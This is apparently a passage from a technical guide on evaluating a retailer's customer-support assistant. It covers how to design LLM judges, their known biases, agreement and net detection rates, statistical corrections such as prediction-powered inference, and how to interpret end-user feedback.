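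The judge should write its reason before its verdict. A language model produces text in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. Reasons also help the team fix the judge. If the judge fails a correct answer about a coat and cites the rule for electrical goods, the team can see that it used the wrong rule. But a judge can give a convincing reason for a wrong verdict, so the team must still compare the judge's verdicts with the labels.

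A pass-or-fail verdict suits a question like "does this answer match the policy?" but works less well for ranking answers. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The two methods conflicted for 23% of pairs, for example when the answer with the lower score won the comparison. Using a finer scale and the probability the model gave to each score reduced this to 15%.

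### What the judge has to read

The evidence a judge reads can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that told a user the passages it had found were not enough to determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. When a judge read only this reply, it found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also read the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range.

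They then compared three judges on a public dataset, with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes. A score of 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. With the source, the cheapest judge did better than a judge that cost at least ten times as much but didn't have the source.

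Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, tested 81 predictions of their theory that they had written down in advance, and only 32 met the bar they had set. The benefit of the source is among their safer results because it was large for all three judges.

The retailer's judge therefore needs the policy that was in force on the date of the conversation. The team should look this up separately rather than reuse what the assistant retrieved, which may be out of date. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

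The judge may need only a short extract from the source. With the most relevant 11%, it found 98% as many real errors as it did with the full source. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints by about a seventh. Stating what the answer had to do reduced them the most.

Giving the judge a model answer is riskier. It helped on questions with a single right answer, but in news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary to the article undid 82% of the gain in precision from supplying the article. Many good summaries differ from any one reference, and the judge probably counted some of the differences as errors. If the retailer's staff wrote an ideal reply for each customer, the judge might fail correct replies that were worded differently.

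A judge that lacks evidence does more damage when a system acts on its complaints. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, a model following detailed instructions met 84% of the requirements at first. After it revised its answers on the advice of a judge that could not see the task, it met 70%. A model told to revise without being given any complaints met 87%. The retailer should not let the assistant rewrite its replies on a judge's advice unless the judge can read the policy.

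A judge sometimes needs evidence that the team can't put in its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence themselves, for example by searching for a fact, running code or inspecting a database. These judges are useful when success depends on something the transcript doesn't record, or on facts the model doesn't know. The survey found uneven gains over ordinary judges, although the benchmarks mostly tested preferences between answers and gave little scope for gathering evidence. For a promised refund, the retailer already knows which record to check, so code can do it more cheaply than a judge. A judge with access to the courier's records might be worth trying when the right record depends on what the customer and the assistant agreed.

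### A judge for the returns policy

A first version of the retailer's prompt could look like this. The team's software fills in the parts in curly brackets.

```
Decide whether a support answer agrees with our returns policy.
Ignore tone, length and anything that is not about returns.

FAIL: A statement about returns contradicts the policy or isn't supported by it, or the answer omits a condition that changes what this customer can do.

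PASS: The policy supports every statement about returns, and the answer omits no such condition. A correct refusal passes.

NOT APPLICABLE: The answer contains no statement about returns, and none was needed.

Policy in force on {date}, with numbered sentences: {policy}
Order details: {order}
Conversation before the answer: {conversation}
Answer to grade: {answer}

For example, an answer that promises a refund for a returned gift is a FAIL, because sentence 7 allows only store credit for gifts. An answer that refuses a return after 45 days is a PASS, because sentence 2 allows only 30 days.

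List each statement about returns with the number of the policy
sentence that supports or contradicts it. Give your reason in one
sentence. On the last line, write PASS, FAIL or NOT APPLICABLE.
```

The third verdict keeps irrelevant answers from counting as passes, which would make the assistant look better than it is. The examples should come from cases experts have labelled, preferably ones an early version of the judge got wrong. The gift example, for instance, is the case the head of support explained.

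The team then needs two more groups of labelled cases, one for tuning the prompt and one for the final test. Each time somebody rewords the prompt to correct a mistake, the prompt fits the tuning cases a little better, but some of this improvement will not carry over to new conversations. The test cases are used to measure how much of it does. If the team looks at the judge's mistakes on the test cases and edits the prompt again, those cases become tuning cases, and the team needs new ones for the next test. Cases used as examples in the prompt can't belong to either group.

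The retailer found policy errors in 7 of the 100 conversations it read, so 200 random conversations would include only about 14 with errors. The team can add failures from complaints or a targeted search until the test set has, say, 40 failures among 200 answers. It should not rely on failures that the judge found, because the judge would seem to miss fewer failures than it does.

### True-positive and false-positive rates

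The true-positive rate is the share of real failures that a judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. The net detection rate is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. The table shows these measures for four possible judges on the retailer's test set.

| Judge | Failures flagged, out of 40 | Good answers flagged, out of 160 | Raw agreement with experts | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Net detection rate |
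|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags one in five at random | 8 | 32 | 68% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Cautious | 32 | 16 | 88% | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Strict | 38 | 40 | 79% | 95% | 25% | 0.70 |

The judge that passes everything agrees with the experts on 80% of the answers but finds none of the 40 failures. Its raw agreement is higher than that of the strict judge, which finds 38 of them. If only 7% of answers failed, raw agreement would be 93% for the judge that passes everything and 89% for the cautious judge. Each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates would stay the same, provided the failures were of the same kinds.

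The cautious and strict judges have the same net detection rate but suit different jobs. If staff will read every flagged conversation, the strict judge may be better because it misses less. If a flag automatically blocks a reply, the cautious judge would disrupt far fewer good conversations.

Both rates are estimates. With 40 failures in the test set, a measured true-positive rate of 80% has a 95% interval from about 65% to 90%. Even a judge whose error rates are known accurately makes mistakes, so the share of answers it flags needs correcting for those mistakes to estimate the assistant's failure rate.

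Some published judges have passed almost everything. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 labels about whether a description was faithful, but it called every description faithful and so missed all three inaccurate ones. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of three models judged which of two sentences was better and agreed with most people on about 95% of pairs. The panel was meant to catch faulty pairs, which made up 5.5% of the set, but it flagged only 1.7%. None of the models tested, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, did this job better than a single human judge.

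Raw agreement can also make a newer judge look worse than an older one. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, had judges check whether documents supported 185 claims about data centres. GPT-4o agreed with people on 90.0% of the claims and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 85.1%. People flagged only 9.5% of the claims, or about 18, so a judge that flagged none would have agreed with them 90.5% of the time, more often than either model did. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of the claims and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. Combined with the agreement rates, this implies that GPT-4o caught about three of the 18 claims and GPT-6 Astra seven or eight. People agreed with each other 88.6% of the time, which implies that one person caught about seven of the claims that another had flagged. GPT-6 Astra was therefore about as good as a second person at finding problems, although it raised more false alarms.

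Correcting for chance helps, but readers also need to check which cases an agreement figure includes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Much of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out cases that people called ties, which are often the hardest. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

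### Known faults and how large they are now

When a judge compares two answers of about equal quality, the order in which it reads them can change its verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the small model Qwen 3 8B favoured one position 69% of the time.

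A judge model's bias towards the first or later answer can reverse between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But when it judged news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 329 of its verdicts, and 273 of these favoured the later summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the later summary in 794 of the 908 verdicts that order affected, although Norman and colleagues found only a slight bias when it judged chatbot answers. A team that compares answers should run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

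Grading answers one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of items in the grading instructions can still affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), even the least affected judge changed its top choice in 21% to 38% of cases when the order changed. The retailer can swap the definitions of PASS and FAIL in its prompt and count how many verdicts change.

Length can mislead a judge because a longer answer contains more that could count in its favour. This bias seems to have weakened. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and for all of them the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011, where 1 would mean that length decided everything. They used a single prompt for comparing answers, so the result may not hold for other designs. The retailer's judge might have a legitimate reason to fail long answers more often, since they contain more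 statements that could be wrong.

A judge may also favour text in its own model's style. One proposed mechanism is that a model assigns higher probability to text like its own and rates more probable text as better. The effect is hard to isolate because a model often judges badly on the questions it answers wrongly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers equally wrong answers from a similar model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

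Order bias can also look like favouritism towards a judge's own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a judge from the Gemma family chose the answer shown first about 88% of the time. Its disagreement with a panel balanced across model families, on 58.3% of comparisons, could have been mistaken for strong family bias. Favouritism matters most when a team compares models from different makers. If both versions of the retailer's assistant use the same model, any favour for that model's style should affect them about equally.

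A judge may be lenient because it does not know enough to recognise an error, because the prompt does not define what counts as one, or because fluent writing hides it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 10 reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. Varying the prompt, the model and the amount of reasoning gave 60 judge designs, which on average marked 96.5% of the answers correctly.

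The level of detail in the prompt barely changed the number of errors, but it changed which kind the judge made. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of the 21 errors (81.3%) were wrong answers that the judge passed. With the longest, about 11 were (52.4%). The choice of model affected the kind of error even more. On the 124 answers where almost all designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash passed a wrong answer, and every error by GPT-5.5 rejected a right one. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so favouritism may have contributed. Using less reasoning made no meaningful difference, which suggests that a team can start with a cheaper, low-reasoning setting.

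The accuracy figure is probably a little too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' consensus as the correct label wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed. The shift in leniency is still a good reason to check both error rates after every prompt change, even if accuracy stays the same. Judges can also be too harsh. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a human expert's overall ratings averaged 0.79 points higher than the judge's on a scale from 1 to 5.

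Finally, a judge may give different verdicts on the same case, for the same reasons that an assistant's answers vary. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, set the temperature high and shuffled the order between runs, so a judge with a clear criterion should be more consistent. For these pairs, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the most common verdict 95% of the time. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

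Repeating a judgement removes random variation but not systematic errors. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical results when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, because it made the same order-based choices each time. They recommend running the test at least three times, and checking for order bias before treating stable results as a sign of quality. A vote among different models can cancel some individual biases. In separate rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models cut the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. But models, like experts, can share a mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared judges of a dental hygiene coach with one another and concluded that only a comparison with experts could show whether any of them was correct.

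### How well judges agree with people on different tasks

Judges do best when they can compare an answer with something known to be correct, as the 96.5% accuracy above suggests. Newer models seem to have become much better at recognising correct answers but only slightly better at predicting people's preferences. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024), 0.61 for GPT-5.4 (2026) and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). On the chatbot comparisons, where people chose the answer they preferred, the same models scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.49. The researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of some models, including GPT-5.4, so those models may do better in normal use.

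LLM judges can sometimes work well on specialist subjects. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges for three narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a formula matched the published one. Five experts labelled a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the judges agreed with them about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Results were weaker in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), where the task resembled checking compliance with a returns policy. Two experts reviewed 100 assessments by a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and accepted 74% and 71% of them. These experts saw the judge's assessments first, which may have made them more willing to agree.

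Advice about a product's design is more a matter of opinion. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates visitors to bank and fashion websites and suggests improvements. They checked a GPT-5.4 judge against three people on 43 suggestions. At first, the judge approved 43% of the suggestions that people considered useless. Its kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48 with a one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively, but with only 43 suggestions that is a difference of about two verdicts, which is weak evidence that the instruction helped. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

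Chowdhury and colleagues compare the judge's kappa with the kappa among the experts, doctoral students who had worked in software companies. The experts' kappa was 0.38 at first and reached 0.72 only after they debated their disagreements. The judge took no part in the debate, so 0.72 is too demanding a standard for it. The 0.38 figure isn't a perfect comparison either, because the judge's kappa measures agreement with the majority, not with individual experts. The judge was probably about as useful as one more independent reviewer, and less useful than a group that could discuss its disagreements.

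The best-known evidence from expert fields comes from older judge models. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 judge with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who chose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field. The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance would give 50%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25.

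The reasons the experts and the judge gave explain some of their disagreement. One psychologist objected to an answer that gave a person a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked this kind of harm and praised answers for following the instructions. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts often wanted short answers that would not overwhelm a client. A newer model might have better information about diet or therapy, but it would still need the profession's definition of a clear answer.

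An LLM judge can misgrade expert work even when it has the correct answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the written exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. The official examiners gave the models' decisions 37, 30 and 8 marks out of 100. A GPT-4o judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 88, 90 and 85. The examiners gave all three decisions 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while the judge gave each 28. The marks for language were much closer. Even to the examiners, the decisions looked professional at first glance. The study covered only three texts and one older judge, so it can't establish how common such failures are. The judge also graded eight criteria at once, and it might have done better with narrower questions, such as whether a cited article exists and applies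 to the case.

### Whether a judge can be valid

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that people adopted LLM judges before anyone had shown them to be valid or reliable. They think enthusiasm for judges depends on four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, work at scale and save money. The first is the most fundamental. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, but those human scores often come from vague instructions and undefined criteria. Agreement then shows that the judge and the people respond to something in common, which may not be the quality the researchers meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges follow their own interpretation of a criterion even when the prompt defines it differently.

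They have good reason to complain. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgement. Meta made the same mistake when it went a long time without auditing its panel of judges.

The best reply is that a judge's validity depends on how it is used, so a team can test it for its own use. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves say that validity depends on context and is a matter of degree. A team that checks answers against a written policy has a defined criterion and can examine how its experts reached their labels, which answers much of the objection. It can also test the judge directly by editing answers. The retailer could take 50 answers that correctly state the 30-day limit and change the limit to 60 days. A valid judge should fail all of them. If the team makes the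 original answers curt without changing the facts, they should still pass. If the verdicts change with the tone, the judge is partly measuring politeness, even if it agrees well with the experts.

The retailer would need to test the judge again before using it for another job. If it starts serving customers in a language with little written material online, it needs new labels in that language, because judges tend to be less consistent in such languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found that researchers working in such settings tended to trust judges too much and usually relied on a single model.

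The reply is weakest where experts don't share a standard. A team can measure how closely a judge follows one psychologist's idea of a good response to someone in distress, but a high score wouldn't show that the psychologist is right. For such criteria, the team can use a judge to find conversations worth reading and have people assess them. The same applies if a judge still has a low net detection rate after the team has narrowed the criterion and supplied the missing evidence.

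## Correcting for a judge's errors

A team can estimate the true failure rate from the share of conversations its judge flags if the team knows how often the judge raises a false alarm or misses a failure.

Suppose the retailer has a judge that decides whether a conversation failed. It flags 85% of real failures (its true-positive rate, TPR) and 10% of good conversations (its false-positive rate, FPR). When 20% of conversations fail, it flags 85% of those, or 17% of all conversations. It also flags 10% of the other 80%, which adds 8%, so the team sees a failure rate of 25%. In general,

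observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

which rearranges to

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

This judge would report a failure rate of 10% for an assistant that never failed. It overstates true rates below 40% and understates those above, because its two kinds of error cancel out only at 40%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with a similar judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates.

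### Net detection rate

The multiplier in the formula, TPR − FPR, is the net detection rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. For the retailer's judge it is 0.75. Luo and Gao use it as their main measure of how faithfully Meta's judges measure quality, partly because it gives the fraction of a real change that appears in the results. If the retailer's true failure rate falls four points, from 20% to 16%, the observed rate falls three points, from 25% to 22%.

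They also prefer the net detection rate to precision, the share of flagged conversations that really failed, because precision depends on how common failures are. The retailer's judge has a precision of 68% when 20% of conversations fail and 31% when 5% do, even though the judge is no worse. Finally, correcting the observed rate means dividing by the net detection rate, so a low value magnifies every uncertainty in the estimate.

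Across Meta's four audits, the net detection rate for failures the agent could have avoided rose from −0.02 to 0.22, then 0.33, then 0.55. A true fall of four points would have appeared as a fall of 0.9 points at the second audit and 2.2 points at the last.

Improving a judge can also make the product appear to improve. If the retailer switched to a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the observed rate would drop from 25% to 22% even if the assistant stayed the same. The retailer hopes to see the same drop from the planned change. Luo and Gao therefore recommend estimating the net detection rate again after any change to the product, the traffic, the labelling guideline, the way people produce reference labels, or the judge's prompt or model.

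### Comparing two versions

To detect the fall from 25% to 22% with 95% confidence and 80% power, the retailer needs this many judged conversations from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.78) / (0.25 − 0.22)² ≈ 3,130

That is more than twice the 1,440 that human reviewers would need, mainly because the judge's errors shrink the measured difference between the versions. Judging both versions costs about $313, which is still far less than human review.

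This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions. Suppose the new version writes in a different style, and the judge wrongly flags 14% of its good conversations instead of 10%. The observed rate for the new version is then

0.14 + (0.85 − 0.14) × 0.16 ≈ 25.4%

A real improvement now looks like a slight decline. Judging more conversations would only measure the misleading difference more precisely.

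People can label conversations from both versions to check whether the judge's errors have changed, but detecting a small change takes many labels. Distinguishing an FPR of 10% from one of 14%, to the same standards, takes about 1,030 good conversations per version. To find that many, reviewers would have to label about 2,500 conversations in total, nearly as many as the 2,880 they would need to compare the versions without a judge. About 100 good conversations per version are enough to detect a larger change, such as a rise from 10% to 25%.

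### Estimating the true failure rate

To estimate the true rate, a team can solve the formula for it:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

An observed rate of 25% gives a corrected rate of (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for LLM judges and notes that it assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR.

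The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the team has only estimates of the TPR and FPR. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 conversations, and experts label another 1,000 chosen at random, which the judge also grades. The experts find 200 failures and 800 good conversations. If the team ignored the judge and used only these labels, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 2.5 points

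The inverted judge rate has three sources of uncertainty: the observed rate from the 5,000 conversations, the FPR from the 800 good ones and the TPR from the 200 failures. In the formula that Lee and colleagues use, these add up to the variance, the square of the standard error:

variance = [0.25 × 0.75 / 5,000 + 0.80² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.20² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 200] / 0.75² ≈ 0.00024

The margin is 1.96 × √0.00024, or about 3.0 points. The team would have gotten a more precise estimate from its human labels alone. Even an unlimited number of judged conversations would only reduce the margin to 2.6 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates would remain. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini was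 accurate enough for the inverted rate to be more precise than human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, developed for machine-learning predictions in general, that does not need the two error rates. The product team takes the judge's rate on the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the rate on the labelled sample. Here the judge flagged 250 of the 1,000 labelled conversations and the experts failed 200, so the judge overstated the rate by five percentage points. Subtracting that from the judge's 25% on the large sample gives an estimate of 20%.

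The margin depends on how much the judge's verdicts differ from the experts'. In the labelled sample, the judge raised a false alarm in 8% of conversations and missed a failure in 3%. If a false alarm counts as +1, a miss as −1 and agreement as 0, the differences have a variance of 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The margin is then

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 5,000 + 0.1075 / 1,000) ≈ 2.4 points

This is only slightly better than the human labels alone, and with a worse judge it could be less precise than they are. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

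estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. Both fail 17% of the labelled conversations. If their verdicts were unrelated, the overlap would be 20% × 25% = 5%, so their covariance is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12. The weight is

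λ = 0.12 / [(1 + 1,000 / 5,000) × 0.25 × 0.75] ≈ 0.53

If the judge flagged 26% of the large sample and 25% of the labelled one, the team would raise the human estimate by about half a point. The tuned method removes the part of the variance that the judge can explain:

variance = (0.20 × 0.80 − 0.53 × 0.12) / 1,000 ≈ 0.000096

This gives a margin of about 1.9 points. With enough labels, the tuned method is at least as precise as human labels alone.

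| Method | 95% margin with 5,000 judged conversations | With unlimited judged conversations | What the labels must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points | ±2.5 | A random sample of current conversations |
| Inverted judge rate | ±3.0 | ±2.6 | Any mix of failures and good cases on which the judge's error rates still hold |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 | ±2.0 | A random sample of current conversations |
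| Tuned form (PPI++) | ±1.9 | ±1.8 | A random sample of current conversations |

Researchers disagree about which correction to recommend. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than inversion in large samples. It also shows that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned form is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues prefer inversion because it still works when the failure rate in the labelled set differs from the rate in current traffic. If the retailer has added failures from complaints to its test set, it can therefore use that set for inversion but not for prediction-powered inference. If it has a fresh random sample, it should use the tuned form of prediction-powered inference.

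### What a judge is good for

The judge contributes little to a single estimate of the failure rate. Without it, experts would have to label about 1,670 conversations to get a margin of 1.9 points, so it replaces about 670 labels, worth $2,000. This saving is useful if the retailer already has a judge, but it is a weak reason to build one, since building and testing a judge also takes labels.

Other judges contribute even less. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 judge configurations on AI responses to workplace tasks. People with experience of each occupation had rated the responses from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning acceptable. All 33 judges ranked responses better than chance, but the share they accepted ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. A judge can rank five responses in exactly the same order as a worker but score each one four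 points lower, giving 1 to 5 where the worker gave 5 to 9.

Lyu and Thompson could correct the average scores using the workers' ratings, but the judges still predicted individual ratings poorly. A judge can shrink the margin of error by at most 1 − √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge explains. Their best judge explained 8.5%, so it could shrink the margin by only about 4%. The retailer's judge explains 48%, so it can shrink the margin by up to 28%, from ±2.5 to ±1.8 points. The gap between the two judges is probably due in part to people differing on what is acceptable, since each response in Lyu and Thompson's study was rated by only one worker.

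A judge is more useful for repeated measurement. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the retailer can run it on 5,000 conversations a month for $250 and detect month-to-month changes of about 2.3 points in the true failure rate. Experts would have to label 2,400 conversations a month, at a cost of $7,200, for the same precision. The retailer would still need to label some conversations regularly to check that the judge's error rates have not changed.

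A judge can also help experts find failures. Experts would find about 20 failures in 100 random conversations, but about 68 in 100 that the judge flagged. They should also read some conversations that the judge did not flag. Only about 4 in 100 of those would be failures, but they are the kinds that the judge misses.

If the judge's verdicts vary between runs, the team also has to decide how many times to query it about each case. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes asking about every case several times, then using the remaining queries on the cases whose average scores are still least certain. In a test on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with GPT-4.1 nano rating helpfulness, the largest error in any average score was 0.27 points after 50,000 queries. Spreading 100,000 queries evenly gave 0.29, so the method needed roughly half as many queries for similar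 accuracy.

This method suits a team that needs a reliable score for each case, for example to decide which replies to block. To estimate an overall failure rate, the retailer would usually learn more by judging new conversations once each. Saha and colleagues measured error against the judge's own long-run average, so their method does not reduce the judge's bias.

### When the correction fails

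These corrections can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's net detection rate was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Inversion with one set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

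Using separate error rates for each model avoided this confident mistake, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's net detection rate for each version and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a sign that shared error rates may mislead, but they can also mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference included zero, yet inversion with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

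Labels from another period can also bias the corrected estimate. Suppose the retailer labelled its 1,000 conversations when 20% were failing, and the true rate has since fallen to 10%. The judge now flags 17.5%. Inversion correctly gives 10%, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 12.5%. The tuned form has the narrowest margin of error, yet it gives 16% because it relies more on the old human rate.

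Inversion also fails if the kinds of failure have changed. For example, if the retailer has fixed the failures that were easiest to spot, the judge might catch only 70% of the rest. It would then flag 16% of conversations, and inversion with the old TPR would give a failure rate of 8% instead of the true 10%.

No correction can make up for errors in the human labels. If the true failure rate is 20% and reviewers miss a fifth of the failures, they will report 16%. Estimates from every method in the table will then center on 16%, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the judge can read the payment records and correctly flags missing refunds that the reviewers overlooked, those flags will count as false alarms. Before blaming the judge for a high false-positive rate, the team should have someone with access to the full evidence review a sample of the apparent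 false positives.

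## Using end-user feedback

The retailer's experts can tell whether an answer matches the returns policy, but only the customer knows whether the courier came, the money arrived, and the answer made sense to someone who had never read the policy. Feedback is often the cheapest way to find out, but a team can easily misread it because few users give any, and those who do can only report what they notice.

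### Explicit and implicit signals

Every signal has more than one possible cause. The table gives examples for the retailer's assistant, which we assume also drafts replies for support staff to edit.

| Signal | What the team can learn | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | Anger at the returns policy, or relief at a refund the shop didn't owe |
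| Star rating | How strongly the user felt | A personal idea of what three stars means, or a late delivery last week |
| Reason picked from a menu | Which part of the product to look at first | The real reason isn't on the menu |
| Written comment | A problem nobody expected | A bad mood and some spare time |
| Interview, or thinking aloud during use | What the user wanted and expected | Politeness to the interviewer, or an artificial task |
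| Rephrasing a question | The assistant misunderstood it | The customer remembered another detail |
| Copying an answer | The answer was worth keeping | The customer wants to quote it in a complaint |
| Editing a draft | What was wrong or missing | Personal taste, or facts that only the editor knew |
| Leaving | The customer has what they need | The customer gave up, or phoned instead |
| Returning | The customer trusts the assistant | The first answer didn't work |

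Users give explicit feedback on purpose, but a simple rating contains little detail. Six of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed questioned its usefulness. One worked on legal research, where an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Another team added a menu of the complaints it most expected.

A feedback menu can only list reasons that users can recognise. The retailer's customer can choose "didn't answer my question", but can't know that the retrieval step fetched last year's policy. At Meta, Luo and Gao separate cases where the agent could have answered from cases where the merchant never supplied the information, because different people have to fix them. The customer gets an unhelpful answer either way, so someone still has to read the conversation to find the cause.

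Implicit signals cover many more users and require no effort from them, but the team has to guess why users acted as they did. Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024) describe this problem at Adobe in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*. In an online shop, adding an item to the basket is closely related to what the shopper wants, but people use an assistant for many purposes and may not achieve them until much later. For example, a customer who asks on Monday how to return a coat may not post it until Saturday.

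### What Microsoft's teams track

Almost all the Microsoft practitioners in the study by Nahar and colleagues rely on a measure called seen-tried-kept, which counts how many users noticed a feature, tried it and used what it produced. Suppose the retailer's support staff see the button for drafting a reply in 1,000 conversations, press it in 300 and send the draft in 150. They sent half of the drafts they requested, but sent a draft in only 15% of the conversations where they saw the button. Before working on the drafts, the team should probably find out why staff so rarely press the button. The 150 may also overstate how many drafts were good, since an employee in a hurry can send a draft without reading it.

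Another measure, Aggregated Session Happiness, counts successful sessions. Nahar and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a feature ten times without a failure. If a single failure makes a session unsuccessful, the measure could fall because people like the feature and use it more. With a 2% chance of failure per use, 98% of sessions with one use succeed, but only 82% of sessions with ten. The measure also misses any failure that the software can't detect.

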